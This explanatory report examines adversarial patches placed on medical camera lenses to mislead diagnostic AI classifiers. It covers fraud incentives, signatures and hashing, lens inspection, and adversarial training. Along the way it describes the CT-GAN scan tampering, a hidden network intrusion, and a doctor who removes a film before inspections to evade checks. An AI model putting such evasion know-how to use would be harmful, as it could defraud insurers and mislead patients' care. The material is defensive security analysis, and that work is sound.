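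Retinal screening uses a camera with a lens, but the classifier's label does not change the fee. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, analyzes two pictures of each eye, according to its maker, Digital Diagnostics (2025). The result is either a referral or another check in a year.

The clinic bills for this under code 92229, which AAPC, an association of medical coders, says covers software that interprets the images without a physician. Medicare's national rate for 2026 is $46.76, according to the camera maker Optos' *2026 Retinal Imaging CPT Codes and Rates* (2026). Alabama Medicaid pays $28.08, once a year, according to its *New Coverage for procedure code 92229*. The private insurer Anthem's *Clinical UM Guideline* lists the code as potentially necessary care. Neither the Medicare fee nor the Alabama fee depends on whether the software finds disease.

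A positive label can even cost the clinic money. Noridian, a contractor that processes Medicare claims, covers annual screening until a test detects retinopathy, after which an ophthalmologist should normally take over. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, an untampered camera clears 820, whom the clinic can screen again the next year for about $38,000 at Medicare's rate. A camera that labels everyone positive clears nobody, so the clinic loses that income at least until specialists send the healthy patients back.

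The eye specialists who receive the referrals would gain, but the camera is usually in someone else's clinic. A company that owned both primary-care clinics and an eye surgery practice would have the access and the motive. Even then, the label would only get the patient to the surgery practice. None of these payment rules requires an insurer to cover eye surgery because a classifier has reported disease, unlike the rule imagined in 2018.

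WISeR, a Medicare pilot programme that began in six states in January 2026, has private companies use AI to review approval requests for more than a dozen kinds of procedure. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, lists the evidence doctors must supply in its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider and Supplier Operational Guide* (2026). For certain knee operations, this includes reports of standing X-rays and the results of MRI scans. For skin substitutes, which cover slow-healing wounds, CGS Medicare's *WISeR Model Q&As* lists wound measurements, progress notes and proof that simpler treatments came first. These are documents about images, so a doctor who wanted to mislead the software would change the wording. A camera that measures wounds could feed a false number into the notes, but a doctor could also just type one in.

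A company reviewing a request either affirms it, which means Medicare will probably pay, or does not. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* states that the aim is to approve requests automatically wherever possible and that a human clinician must review every refusal. As in dentistry, false approvals are the errors that a person is least likely to review.

The pilot also provides a real parallel to the part of the 2018 argument about insurers, because the companies receive a percentage of the savings from their reviews. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found that their pay depends on requests that did not lead to a paid claim. A company that wanted to refuse more requests would not need to tamper with a camera, because it runs the software. CMS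 tries to limit this incentive with audits and by withholding the company's payment for a case when the patient wins an appeal.

Doctors now have a stronger reason to look for ways around the software. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, writes that government records show widespread delays and denials. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarizes a *JAMA* study which found that in the program's first six months, epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to other states and the other targeted services by about 20%. Experts consider these procedures low-value, so part of that drop is what CMS wanted.

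### Cheaper ways to cheat

Even a doctor with the right camera and the right insurer has easier options. The most common is upcoding, billing for a more expensive service than the one performed. The 2019 article also mentions doctors who exaggerate how long a patient was under anaesthesia. Some practices are not clearly fraud, because every code on the claim can be true. For example, the Endocrine Society, a professional association, advised doctors treating patients with obesity to bill for component diseases, such as high blood pressure, instead of "metabolic syndrome", which insurers would probably refuse to pay for.

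Hospitals already employ people to optimise billing. Finlayson cited billing costs of up to $99,000 per physician per year, and some of the doctors he spoke to hoped for software that would optimise billing. A doctor can explain a wrong billing code as a mistake, but would find it much harder to explain a computed pattern on a lens.

Cheating with images does not require a classifier either. A dentist can send one patient's X-ray with another patient's claim. Pearl Protect looks for this by computing a fingerprint of each submitted picture and comparing it with earlier claims, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Pearl AI computer vision breakthrough*, a press release. The product's existence suggests that insurers consider reused pictures a real problem, though the company has an interest in saying so.

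In 2022 a federal jury in Wisconsin convicted a dentist who had damaged patients' teeth with a drill and sent insurers pictures of the damage as proof that the patients needed crowns. Like the doctor in the lens-patch scenario, he tampered before the device recorded anything, so the files were unaltered and showed the right patients. But he changed the teeth instead of the camera, so his pictures could also convince a human reviewer.

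The strongest reason to think fraudsters would turn to adversarial patches, despite having simpler methods, is that insurers can block those methods. Finlayson and colleagues expected that once insurers checked whether each picture of a mole showed the right patient, fraudsters would switch from swapping pictures to making adversarial changes, which pass that check. Pearl Protect is a step toward such checks. However, fraudsters who can no longer swap pictures can still tilt the camera or send the worst-looking of several genuine photographs, without computing any pattern.

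An attacker may not need to fool the software for long, either. CMS plans to exempt doctors from WISeR reviews if they submit at least ten requests in an assessment period and enough of them are approved. The exemption would last for a set period, such as a year or more, with at most ten record requests a year to check on them. A similar rule for image-based approvals would reward someone who cheated only briefly, and they could remove a sticker from the lens before anyone inspected it.

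### Why no case is known

Finlayson and colleagues knew of no sophisticated adversarial attack in health care in 2019, and no case of a patched medical camera seems to have become public since. The poor payoff is a better reason than the lack of reports to think such attacks are rare, because an attack could go unrecognised. A successful patch produces what look like ordinary false alarms, which specialists expect. Someone who finds a film or a few faint dots on a lens will probably wipe them off.

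Defrauded insurers may have little reason to investigate. An Indiana law gives insurers only 180 days after paying a claim to take the money back, down from two years, and according to Dental Economics it makes no exception for fraud. An insurer might still report an old scheme to the police, but the shorter deadline reduces how much money it could recover by investigating.

Suppose ten clinics had used a patch, and each had a 5% chance of somebody recognising and publicly reporting it. The chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

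## What file-integrity checks can and cannot prove

Premise 4, that a patched picture passes every file check, is the easiest of the five to establish, because those checks start only after the camera has written the file. The checks are still useful because they would stop some simpler attacks, and the records they rely on could help a clinic trace its patients after somebody found a patch.

### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

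A hash function turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length code. SHA-256, a common hash function, gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same file always gives the same code, and changing one pixel by one grey level changes about half the bits. The sum of the pixel values would be a poor hash, because somebody could brighten one pixel and darken another by the same amount without changing the sum.

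A hash protects a file only if the attacker cannot reach the original hash. Someone who can replace a picture on a server can usually replace a hash stored beside it. A digital signature avoids this problem with a pair of keys, a private one that the camera keeps secret and a public one that anyone may have. In the RSA method, the camera raises the hash h to a secret power d, divides by a large public number n and keeps the remainder s as the signature. The receiver raises s to a public power e, divides by n and should get h back:

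s = h^d mod n, and s^e mod n = h

If n = 33, the private key is d = 7 and the public key is e = 3, the camera signs a picture with the hash 4 by computing 4⁷ = 16,384 and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 16. The receiver computes 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33, and compares this with the hash of the file that arrived. If somebody has edited the file and its hash is now 5, the two numbers do not match, and the editor cannot make a new signature without knowing d. In practice n typically has more than 600 digits. A certificate from an authority that the receiver trusts confirms who owns the public key.

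A trusted timestamp adds a date that the camera's owner cannot choose. The camera sends the picture's hash to an outside service, which adds the time, signs both and returns the result without receiving the picture. This proves that the picture existed by that time, which prevents someone from backdating a new picture but not from passing off an old one as new.

To sign data under DICOM (2026), the standard for storing and transmitting medical images, a device hashes the data, encrypts the hash with its private RSA key and attaches a certificate. Timestamps are optional. The standard still permits the old hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, for which researchers have produced pairs of different files with the same hash.

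The "Creator" signature is the most relevant to a camera. According to DICOM (2024), it can verify that the pixel data "has not been altered since its initial creation", but devices are not required to make one. An "Authorization" signature identifies a technician or physician instead of a machine. Under DICOM, the device determines who that person is, for example by a login or a smart card.

DICOM has a profile that protects images in transit using TLS, the encryption that also protects web pages. It requires encryption and integrity checks on everything sent, and the connection drops if a check fails. Each machine can also check the other's identity. But TLS protects an image only while it travels between machines, so someone with access to the archive can still edit the file after it arrives.

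### One photograph, two attacks

The table follows a photograph of a healthy retina through two invented mornings at a clinic that uses all these protections. It shows four characters in place of each full hash.

| Time | Someone edits the file | Someone patches the lens |
|---|---|---|
| 8:30 | The lens is clean | A doctor puts a patterned film on the lens |
| 9:00 | The sensor records a clean picture | The sensor records a picture with the pattern in it |
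| 9:00 | The camera computes the hash 7c1e and signs it | The camera computes the hash b294 and signs it |
| 9:01 | An outside service timestamps 7c1e | An outside service timestamps b294 |
| 9:05 | An intruder adds a pattern to the file | Nobody touches the file |
| 9:06 | The classifier's server computes 51d0, which does not match | The classifier's server computes b294, which matches |
| 9:07 | The server rejects the picture | The classifier labels the picture "disease" |

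A valid signature proves that the file has not changed since the camera signed it, but not that the light from the retina reached the sensor undisturbed. The patched picture will therefore pass the same check later at the archive and the insurer. A stronger key would make no difference, since the pattern is part of what the camera signs. The signature might even help the doctor, if an investigator took it as proof that the picture was genuine.

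Signing a photograph later in the process leaves more opportunities to tamper with it first. In the San Diego trial, a program on a desktop computer transmits the photographs. If that computer made the first signature, malicious software on it could alter a photograph before signing, and the altered version would pass every later check.

### The proposal to hash images at capture

In 2018 Finlayson and colleagues suggested that imaging devices store a hash of every image as soon as they generate it, for reference if anyone later suspected tampering. They also suggested having a third party process the raw images, so that neither the clinic nor the insurer could manipulate them. They based this idea on the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), the federal rules on how American laboratories handle and analyse patient samples.

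In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues described a check in which investigators would compare the hash taken at capture with the hash of the data that the classifier received. They argued that regulators could easily extend CLIA to cover such practices, but that hospitals would need systems to capture the hashes and store them securely. Adopting such systems could take a long time. The 2018 paper pointed out that most American hospitals in 2013 still coded diagnoses with a system published in 1978, although its replacement had come out in 1990.

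The 2018 paper also warned that hashing at the point of capture would be ineffective if an attacker applied a patch "upstream from the image capture itself". The 2019 article does not repeat this warning, though it claims only that a hash would reveal changes made after acquisition. In one of its own examples, a dermatologist tilts the camera to get a different label, and the resulting image would also pass the hash check.

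The laboratory comparison suggests a better defence than the one Finlayson and colleagues drew from it. Tracking a blood sample shows that nobody swapped it, but not that the analyser works. CLIA therefore also requires laboratories to test control samples with known values. The equivalent for a camera is to photograph a reference target whose correct image is known.

### Tampering that a signature would catch

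Signatures are much more useful against someone who changes an image after capture. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to add lung tumours to CT scans or remove them. Their program cuts a small cube out of the scan, generates tissue that fits the surroundings and pastes it back.

Three radiologists read 80 scans without knowing that researchers had altered 60 of them. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added tumours and found none in 81 of 90 readings of scans with tumours removed. A prize-winning cancer-detection program diagnosed cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours. In a second trial, radiologists who knew about the attack spotted more of the added tumours, but the removals still fooled them about nine times in ten.

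With a hospital's permission, the team also tested whether an intruder could access the scans. They entered the radiology department at night, after cleaners had opened the doors, and hid a small computer between a CT scanner's workstation and the archive network. Installing it took 30 seconds. When they scanned a medical dummy, the workstation sent the images twice, once without encryption and once over a TLS connection that left the contents readable. DICOM's current TLS profile does not allow such connections.

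If the workstation had signed the scan before sending it, any change made by the hidden computer would have invalidated the signature. Mirsky and colleagues call signing by the scanner the best way to detect the attack, provided the radiologist's software verifies the signature. The software would also have to reject unsigned scans, because otherwise an intruder could delete the signature and the scan would look like one from a machine that never signs.

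Another option is watermarking, which hides a signal in the image that tampering damages. Mirsky and colleagues found no medical product that used it, perhaps because the added noise could interfere with diagnosis. Watermarking would not expose a patch either, because the camera would add the signal to an image that already contained the lens pattern.

Even legitimate changes can invalidate a signature, as when an archive rewrites numbers in another format before forwarding a file. Under DICOM, a system therefore removes signatures that such changes may have broken and re-signs whatever it verified on arrival. The classifier's server may then receive only the archive's signature and have to rely on the archive having checked the camera's.

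### How widely hospitals use these protections

Nobody seems to have surveyed how many hospitals sign their images, but the number is probably very small. In 2007, *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results* attributed this to the lack of a widespread system for issuing and checking certificates. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues reported that some vendors offered signatures but that they had not seen an archive use them. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) states that healthcare facilities do not deploy DICOM's security features and that software often lacks them.

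Diagnostic Imaging's *Protecting PACS and Medical Imaging Steps to Cyber Safety* describes a team of security specialists that recommended TLS but not signatures, because too many questions about using signatures remained open. The DICOM standard leaves much of the work to the hospital, since it assumes that a device can obtain certificates securely and has some way to check the ones it receives. A March 2026 DICOM draft still lists support for old signatures and products as an open issue.

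Encryption is easier to measure from outside. Brüggemann and colleagues scanned the internet in October 2025 and found 9,141 DICOM services, only 4.6% of which supported TLS. That total includes some decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers. In *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) filtered out likely decoys, which reduced their own count by 39%. Of the remaining 4,021 addresses, 3,979 accepted unencrypted connections from strangers. The team also installed six products from five vendors, and none encrypted images or required a login for DICOM connections by default.

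These scans probably make hospitals look worse than they are, because a DICOM service should not be reachable from the internet. *IT development in radiology*, an update from the European Society of Radiology, reports that 77% of the organisations it assessed used secure DICOM connections to exchange data with outsiders. But an archive company with more than 2,000 installations told Mirsky and colleagues that its customers did not encrypt traffic inside the hospital because doing so was not common practice.

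Hospitals have reason to be cautious about strict signature checks. Brüggemann and colleagues point out that an expired certificate can cut the connection between medical devices, so encryption inside the hospital may not be worth the risk. Similarly, a viewer that rejected every image without a valid signature might keep a surgeon from seeing an urgent scan.

Premise 4 is still true, but all this makes it less important to an attacker, because passing an integrity check is an advantage only if somebody runs one. At a clinic that doesn't sign its images, a dishonest employee with access to the files can add noise to them directly and avoid the optical difficulties of a lens patch. If clinics began to sign and check every image, tampering with the lens would become more attractive by comparison.

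### Signing cameras, provenance standards and logs

News organisations also need to know where pictures come from, and some camera makers now sell models that sign each photograph as they save it. Many of these models follow C2PA, an industry standard for attaching a signed history to a picture. The history can include the device's name and any later edits, such as cropping, which a plain hash check would report as tampering. In a clinic, a signing camera would also protect the picture on its way to the desktop computer.

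File-integrity checks would not expose a lens patch. In Oda and Takemoto's experiment, tablets with stickers on their cameras photographed moles on a monitor. If the tablets had signed those photographs, every signature would have been valid, even though there was no patient in front of the camera. Some cameras also record depth, which can reveal a photograph of a flat screen, but a film on the lens does not change the scene's depth.

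An append-only log protects a whole series of records. The log computes a new code for each record r from the record and the previous code:

Lₙ = H(Lₙ₋₁, rₙ)

H is a hash function, so changing or removing an old record changes every code after it. If someone outside the clinic keeps a copy of the latest code, the clinic cannot alter earlier records unnoticed. Suppose a doctor removes a patch before an inspection, deletes the month's most suspicious pictures and adds a record of a lens cleaning that never took place. The log would show the deletion and the late entry, but it would not have revealed the patch while it was in use.

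Signatures and logs can preserve evidence of a lens patch even though they cannot detect one. If the same mark appears in hundreds of pictures signed by the camera, the doctor cannot plausibly blame a network intruder, and investigators know to examine the camera. An Authorization signature would also show who approved each picture.

### Finding the patients afterwards

The number of patients a clinic must trace after finding a patch depends on its records. Suppose a clinic has three cameras, each of which photographs 15 patients a day, five days a week, and someone finds a patch on one lens. If that lens was last recorded as inspected nine weeks ago, the clinic must trace 675 patients. If the pictures don't show which camera took them, it must trace 2,025. With weekly inspections and a record of which camera took each picture, it would have to trace at most 75.

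The Creator signature can help because it must cover any equipment details in the file. In DICOM these can include the serial number, the software version and the date of the last calibration, but many of these fields are optional. Innolitics' listing of the standard shows that the fields identifying the device that created a file, and when an archive last corrected or converted it, are optional too. The data every Creator signature must cover includes sections specific to CT, MRI and ultrasound but none specific to eye photographs. A fundus camera's zoom and flash settings, which can affect how a pattern shows, might therefore be left out of the signature unless the manufacturer chose to include them.

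Maintenance records give the clinic a date when the lens was clean, but only if they are true. A signature proves who wrote the record, but a doctor who attached a patch could also sign a statement that the lens was clean. A record from an outside technician is therefore stronger evidence.

The clinic should also keep the raw images, from before the camera's software adjusts brightness and compresses the file. If someone has measured the film's opacity α and brightness γ at each point, the blending formula for a lens sticker can be reversed:

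x = (x′ − α·γ) / (1 − α)

In the earlier example, a dot with opacity 0.2 and brightness 0.1 changed a pixel from 0.6 to 0.5. Reversing the formula gives (0.5 − 0.02) / 0.8 = 0.6. This works less well on a processed picture, because the camera's adjustments change the relation between brightness and light. Whoever finds the film should keep it, because wiping it off destroys the best means of measuring it. A corrected picture could help the clinic decide whom to call back first.

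The score can also help decide which pictures to re-read first. A record that contains only the label "disease" gives no way to rank the flagged patients. If the patch shifted every score by roughly the same amount, up or down, their order still holds, and a specialist can start with the highest scores.

The record should also include the classifier's version and threshold, so that the clinic can check whether a software update, rather than the patch, changed some of the labels. A company that runs the classifier on its own server can store the whole record itself, out of reach of anyone at the clinic.

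## Checking the capture device

A lens patch leaves no trace in a file's history, but someone who examines the camera while the patch is attached may find it. Nobody appears to have tested such checks against an adversarial pattern on a medical camera, so the case for each one rests on optics and on experience with ordinary dirt and faults.

### Inspecting, cleaning and sealing the lens

The simplest check is to shine a light across the front of the lens and look. This would show the edge of a film or a group of printed dots, but not a mark on a lens deeper inside the camera.

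Eye clinics already look for dirt in their pictures. According to the University of Rochester Medical Center's *Quick guide to successful photos*, dust appears as out-of-focus spots that stay in the same place in all images. The guide advises photographers to wipe the lens gently with a microfibre cloth and, if that fails, to call the eye-care programme's team to remove the dirt. An adversarial film with blurred dots fits the same description. Wiping would probably not remove it, so an honest photographer who followed the guide would call in someone from outside.

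A tamper-evident seal breaks when somebody opens whatever it covers. A clinic could put one across the camera's housing, to protect the inner lenses, and another on a cap that covers the front lens at night. The cap's seal might expose a night-time intruder, like the researchers who entered the radiology department for *CT-GAN*, but not a doctor, who has to break it every morning to use the camera. Both seals are untested proposals.

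### Photographing something known

A picture of an evenly lit, evenly coloured surface should be even. Any variation comes from the surface, the lighting or the camera. For a retinal camera, the surface would have to sit inside a model eye, because the camera relies on the eye's lens to focus.

Two such pictures at different brightness levels are enough to measure a film. Subtracting one from the other removes the film's brightness γ from the blending formula, x′ = (1 − α)·x + α·γ, and leaves its opacity α:

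α = 1 − (x₁′ − x₂′) / (x₁ − x₂)

Suppose the true fields have brightness 0.8 and 0.4, and one pixel records them as 0.66 and 0.34. The difference has shrunk from 0.40 to 0.32, so α is 0.2, and the formula then gives a γ of 0.1. A clinic needs these two values to correct its patients' photographs.

A test target with known details can also show whether the device preserves faint features. CancerCare Manitoba (2023) describes a monthly test in which the province's X-ray departments use two acrylic blocks, one containing a pattern of low-contrast discs. Staff register the blocks as a "QC patient" under a standard name, which helps physicists elsewhere troubleshoot.

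A retinal clinic could photograph a model eye with a healthy retina and send the image to the classifier. If the classifier labelled it "disease", something would be wrong with the camera, the classifier or the model eye. This would test the label directly, but one model eye is a small sample. A patch that turned half of all healthy images positive would go undetected half the time with one model eye, and about 3% of the time with five different ones, if the results were independent. The classifier might also reject a model eye as ungradable.

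### Why the pattern stays put

Suppose a patient looks slightly to one side between two photographs, and the retina shifts 200 pixels to the left. A haemorrhage shifts with the retina, but a dot on the camera lens stays in the same place in the frame. If software then aligns the retina in the two photographs, the two images of the haemorrhage overlap, but the dot appears twice, 200 pixels apart.

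Other movements help to locate a mark. The table assumes a camera whose front lens or lens cover can turn.

| Where the mark is | Patient looks aside | Operator turns the front lens | Operator drags the picture across the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | Moves | Stays | Moves |
| Front lens | Stays | Turns | Moves |
| Sensor | Stays | Stays | Moves |
| Monitor | Stays | Stays | Stays |

Under the NHS breast-screening protocol, *Commissioning and Routine Testing of Full Field Digital Mammography Systems* (2025), physicists rotate the test block and image it again to rule out a flaw in the block. They also drag the image across the display to rule out a fault in the monitor.

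English eye clinics could do this check without an extra photograph. The NHS guidance on camera approval, *Diabetic eye screening* (2025), accepts only two-field photography, which takes two views of each retina, for systematic screening. A person or program would still have to compare the two views for marks that stay in the same place in the frame. The comparison would miss a haze that covered the whole frame evenly, because the haze would look the same after any shift. Photographing the patient with a second camera would catch the haze too, because it replaces all the optics.

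### What quality control covers now

Routine checks of retinal cameras are much less specific than those of X-ray machines. England's audit schedule for eye screening, *Diabetic eye screening* (2024), recommends an annual audit to confirm that equipment has been checked, that cameras have similar settings and that their resolution is high enough for grading. It sets no numerical limit for marks on the lens. The international standard for fundus cameras, ISO 10940, covers properties such as resolution and field of view, and is mainly for testing a camera's design.

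No routine test with a numerical limit seems to be in general use for dermatoscopes. For endoscopes, the American guidance ST91 calls for staff to inspect the instrument under magnification every time they clean it. Staff who follow it look at the lens often, but they are looking for soil and damage.

X-ray detectors have no lens, but their tests show how a uniform-field check is done in practice. *Acceptance Testing and Quality Control of Digital Radiographic Imaging Systems* (Gauntt, Ranger and colleagues, 2024) sets out tests for the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, and *ACPSEM position paper* (Ireland, Perdomo and colleagues, 2024) does so for Australia and New Zealand.

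| Programme | Check | How often | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS breast screening | Measure the image of an even acrylic block at the centre and corners | Every six months | 5 percentage points above the baseline |
| Ireland and colleagues, clinic staff | Look at an even image | Monthly | Uniform, with no significant artefacts |
| Ireland and colleagues, physicist | Measure the centre and corners | Every two years | Less than 10% difference |
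| Gauntt and colleagues, physicist | Look at an even image | Yearly | Judgement of clinical importance |
| Gauntt and colleagues, physicist | Measure uniformity | Optional after the first test | The baseline or the maker's limit |

Gauntt and colleagues recommend visual inspection as well as measurement because no software can be guaranteed to find every artefact. Software finds only the kinds its designers understood, and many computed patterns would be of a kind they had never considered.

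X-ray machines also calibrate their detectors by flat-fielding. They record an even exposure and use it to cancel any unevenness that stays the same between images. If an object were stuck to the detector during this calibration, later images would lose its shadow and probably much of its effect on a classifier. Once somebody removed the object, the correction would leave a bright patch in its place until the next calibration. A clinic that finds a fixed pattern should therefore photograph it before recalibrating.

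### Whether a faint pattern would exceed the limit

The English retinal guidance gives no number, so the X-ray limits are the best available standard. Oda and Takemoto misled skin-cancer apps with stickers they described as visually imperceptible. They modelled each dot with a maximum opacity of 0.2 and a radius of one-tenth of the image size. On a uniform field, a black dot like this would lower the brightness by 20% at its centre and by about 11% on average within one radius. A dot half as bright as the field would lower it by 10% and 5.5%.

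If the measurement fell on the dot and covered an area of the same size, the black dot would just exceed the Australian limit of 10% and the lighter dot would pass. But the British protocol typically uses squares of 5 mm by 5 mm, and five of them cover only 0.17% of a 24 by 30 cm image. A single dot between the centre and a corner could lie outside all five squares, although a pattern of 25 broad dots would be much harder to miss.

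The British test measures the largest difference between any corner and the centre, as a percentage of the centre reading. If the centre reads 1,000 and the corners read 980, 990, 985 and 980, the baseline is 2%. Suppose a faint dot then darkens the last corner by 4%, to 941. The result is now 5.9%, which is 3.9 points above the baseline, so the machine passes.

A better test for dots compares each part of the image with its neighbours, as Gauntt and colleagues also propose. The natural fading from centre to edge changes little between neighbouring regions, but a dot should stand out. Li, Greene and colleagues (2016) tried such tests on real detectors in *Evaluation of cassette‐based digital radiography detectors using standardized image quality metrics* and found that the results depended on the size of the region. Ireland and colleagues recommend moving a small region across the whole image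 and mapping the variation within it. This map is very sensitive to small defects, but it might barely show a wide blur because the blur changes so gradually.

A camera that records colour needs a separate limit for each colour, because a test of overall brightness could miss a dot. For example, if a grey field has red, green and blue values of 0.5, a reddish dot with values of 1.0, 0.25 and 0.25 at an opacity of 0.2 would change the picture to 0.6, 0.45 and 0.45. The average would still be 0.5, though red would have risen by 20% and green and blue would have fallen by 10%.

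These patterns are easy enough to measure, but they pass because the limits are loose. If random noise changes each pixel by about 5%, averaging a block of 100 by 100 pixels reduces the noise to 0.05%. A 1% dip would then be 20 times the noise, provided the lighting was steady and the clinic had an earlier picture from a clean lens.

The looseness makes sense because these tests are meant to protect images for human readers. Gauntt and colleagues advise physicists to ask a radiologist whether an artefact matters, and consider it a pitfall to use display settings that make unimportant ones obvious. The other two programmes use high-contrast settings to bring out subtle differences. An adversarial pattern is meant to affect a classifier and not a person, so a radiologist could correctly say that it doesn't matter to human readers even though it misleads the software. A clinic could instead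 set the limit by adding fainter and fainter patterns to clean images until they no longer changed the classifier's labels. This too is only a proposal, and it would cover only the patterns tested.

### Dirt detectors from the car industry

Mud and rain can dirty a car's outside cameras, so researchers have built programs that recognise a dirty lens. *SoilingNet* (2019) describes two uses that would also suit a clinic. The program can trigger a cleaning system, and it can either lower the confidence of the software that reads the picture or switch that software off. A retinal camera that detected a suspicious mark could prompt the operator to wipe the lens, then return "ungradable" if the mark remained.

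The car programs differ in how finely they describe the dirt. *WoodScape* (2019) separates opaque soiling, typically mud and dust, from transparent soiling such as water, but notes that water often makes parts of the picture opaque too. *TiledSoilingNet* (2020) divides the picture into tiles and estimates how much of each is covered, which takes less computing than tracing the outline of the dirt.

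A lens sticker would most resemble the transparent kind of lens dirt. *Let's Get Dirty* (2019) shows that one semi-transparent water drop can strongly affect programs that detect objects. It also uses a generative network to produce artificial dirt for training. A developer of retinal software could likewise add simulated dots to clean photographs and train a detector on the results, without putting stickers on any cameras.

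A high success rate on mud and raindrops would still be weak evidence that a detector can catch a sticker, because an attacker with a copy of the detector could search for a pattern that changes the diagnosis without setting off the alarm. Nobody appears to have published a detection rate for computed patterns on a medical lens. The car's owner also wants a clean lens, but the doctor in the 2018 scenario may not.

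### Who runs the check

Quality control normally relies on the tester wanting an honest result. Under the Australian recommendations, clinic staff or a physicist carry out the monthly checks, with a physicist supervising. AAPM (2015), from the American physicists' association, gives staff a fault tree for deciding what to do about a problem. These routines work well against worn parts and forgetful staff. However, a doctor who wanted the adversarial pattern on the camera could remove the film, photograph the test target and put the film back, so the record would be accurate for the test but would not show the camera's condition when it photographs patients.

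Self-checks are almost useless against an owner who attached the pattern, though they could expose one that somebody else attached. Surprise visits work better. Suppose a doctor uses a patterned film on one working day in five, and an inspector who visits on random days always recognises it when it is in use. The chance of finding it at least once in n visits is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 20% for one visit, 59% for four and 93% for twelve. These figures are optimistic because they assume the doctor has no time to peel off the film while the inspector waits at reception.

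The software company could give doctors less warning of a check by requiring a picture of a test target at random moments between patients, but removing a film from the lens might take only seconds. A check that uses the patient's own photographs is harder to cheat, because a doctor who takes the film off for the check also takes it off for the diagnosis. Comparing two views is one such check. Alternatively, the camera could light its own front lens and take a reference picture immediately before or after each flash. No published study has tested either method against a lens patch.

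Clinics already have a step in each examination where such a check could go. Guidance from the NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme, updated in March 2026, covers how staff should judge image quality and handle inadequate pictures. If they cannot take a picture at all, they must record why. A warning about a fixed mark could appear at the same point, but if the operator could dismiss it, a copy would have to go to somebody outside the clinic.

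Outside servicing removes the conflict of interest only if the technician does not depend on the clinic for work. Rochester's programme sends its own team, which looks safer in this respect than a contractor whom the doctor hires and can replace. The expert team for the NHS purchasing framework is also independent, but it tests what a camera can do before a clinic buys it. A technician also has enough access to attach a pattern, so it would help if someone else did the next inspection.

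Even an honest inspection can't rule out later tampering. If a camera sees 75 patients a week, as in the earlier tracing example, a film attached just after a six-monthly test could affect 1,950 people before the next one.

### What regulators and professional bodies ask

The professional guidance of 2025 and 2026 covers security and image quality but apparently not interference with the optical path. The Cancer Letter's *American College of Radiology approves first ever Practice Parameter* (2026) reports that the college's council approved guidance on imaging AI, written jointly with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. In the text put to the council, the college recommends that technologists who work with an AI product learn to judge the quality of the images it receives and to correct problems. Under the same text, physicists help to verify the input, and practices monitor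 accuracy, log each time a clinician overrides the software, and decide who may switch it off.

A clinic that did all this might well notice an adversarial patch on a camera, even though the guidance does not mention such patches. But the guidance is voluntary and written for radiology, where few machines have a lens. Its security advice covers networks, logins and encryption, and it leaves out AI used to acquire images.

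The two organisations' security guidelines appeared in a separate white paper in August 2025. AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity* lists its physical protections as layers of access control, fire protection and backup power. Four of the paper's authors presented physical, technical and administrative safeguards at SIIM's 2026 meeting, mainly as a defence against ransomware, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026). Locked doors would keep strangers away from the camera but would not stop the doctor in the 2018 scenario, who has a key.

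American law takes a similar approach. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required makers of internet-connected devices to plan for security flaws and list their software components, but a film on a lens does not exploit a software flaw. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices comes closer to covering this attack, because the threats it lists include inputs crafted to deceive a model. However, the guidance is for manufacturers and does not require clinics to inspect lenses.

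The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires makers to protect powered devices, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop them working as intended. The EU's AI Act names adversarial examples among the attacks that high-risk systems must address where appropriate. The version adopted in 2024 applied this duty to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028.

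A photograph taken through a computed pattern could count as an adversarial example under the Act, although it does not mention optics. But the Act requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", and a doctor using the clinic's own camera is arguably neither unauthorised nor a third party.

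## Making the classifier harder to fool

In the 2018 scenario, the doctor controls the camera, but the classifier runs on the company's server. The doctor therefore can't tamper with a defence built into the classifier, and the company can install it for every clinic at once. *IPG* (2025), a paper on training against patches, sorts such defences into three groups: training the classifier to withstand attacks, finding and removing the patch, and using certified methods, which prove that no patch up to a stated size can change the label. But it calls comprehensive protection "an elusive goal".

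Researchers measure a defence by its clean accuracy, the share of untouched images that the defended classifier labels correctly, and its robust accuracy, the share it labels correctly under attack. Robust accuracy means much less if the attacker did not know about the defence. An attack is adaptive if its designer knew the defence and tried to get around it.

### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, the classifier learns from attacked images that carry their correct labels. Hirano and colleagues tried this on Inception V3, one of the seven designs they had attacked. They computed ten universal patterns against the network and added a randomly chosen one to each image in half the training set. They trained the network on this mixture for five more passes, then computed a fresh pattern against the retrained network and measured its effect. They repeated the whole cycle five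 times. Each test therefore simulated an attacker who knew the defence.

| Images | Given the target label: before, after (no pattern) | Labels changed by an untargeted pattern: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Skin, target melanoma | 95%, 30% (10%) | 92.2%, 82.1% |
| OCT, target new blood vessels | 95%, 25% (25%) | 70.2%, 13.1% |
| Chest X-ray, target pneumonia | 95%, 50% (50%) | 81.7%, 46.7% |

The figures for targeted patterns are approximate. On OCT images and X-rays, retraining removed the effect of these patterns without affecting accuracy on clean images. This is the most encouraging medical result for any of these defences, because the lens-patch scenario needs a targeted pattern. But on skin images, the retrained classifier still labelled 30% of ordinary moles as melanomas.

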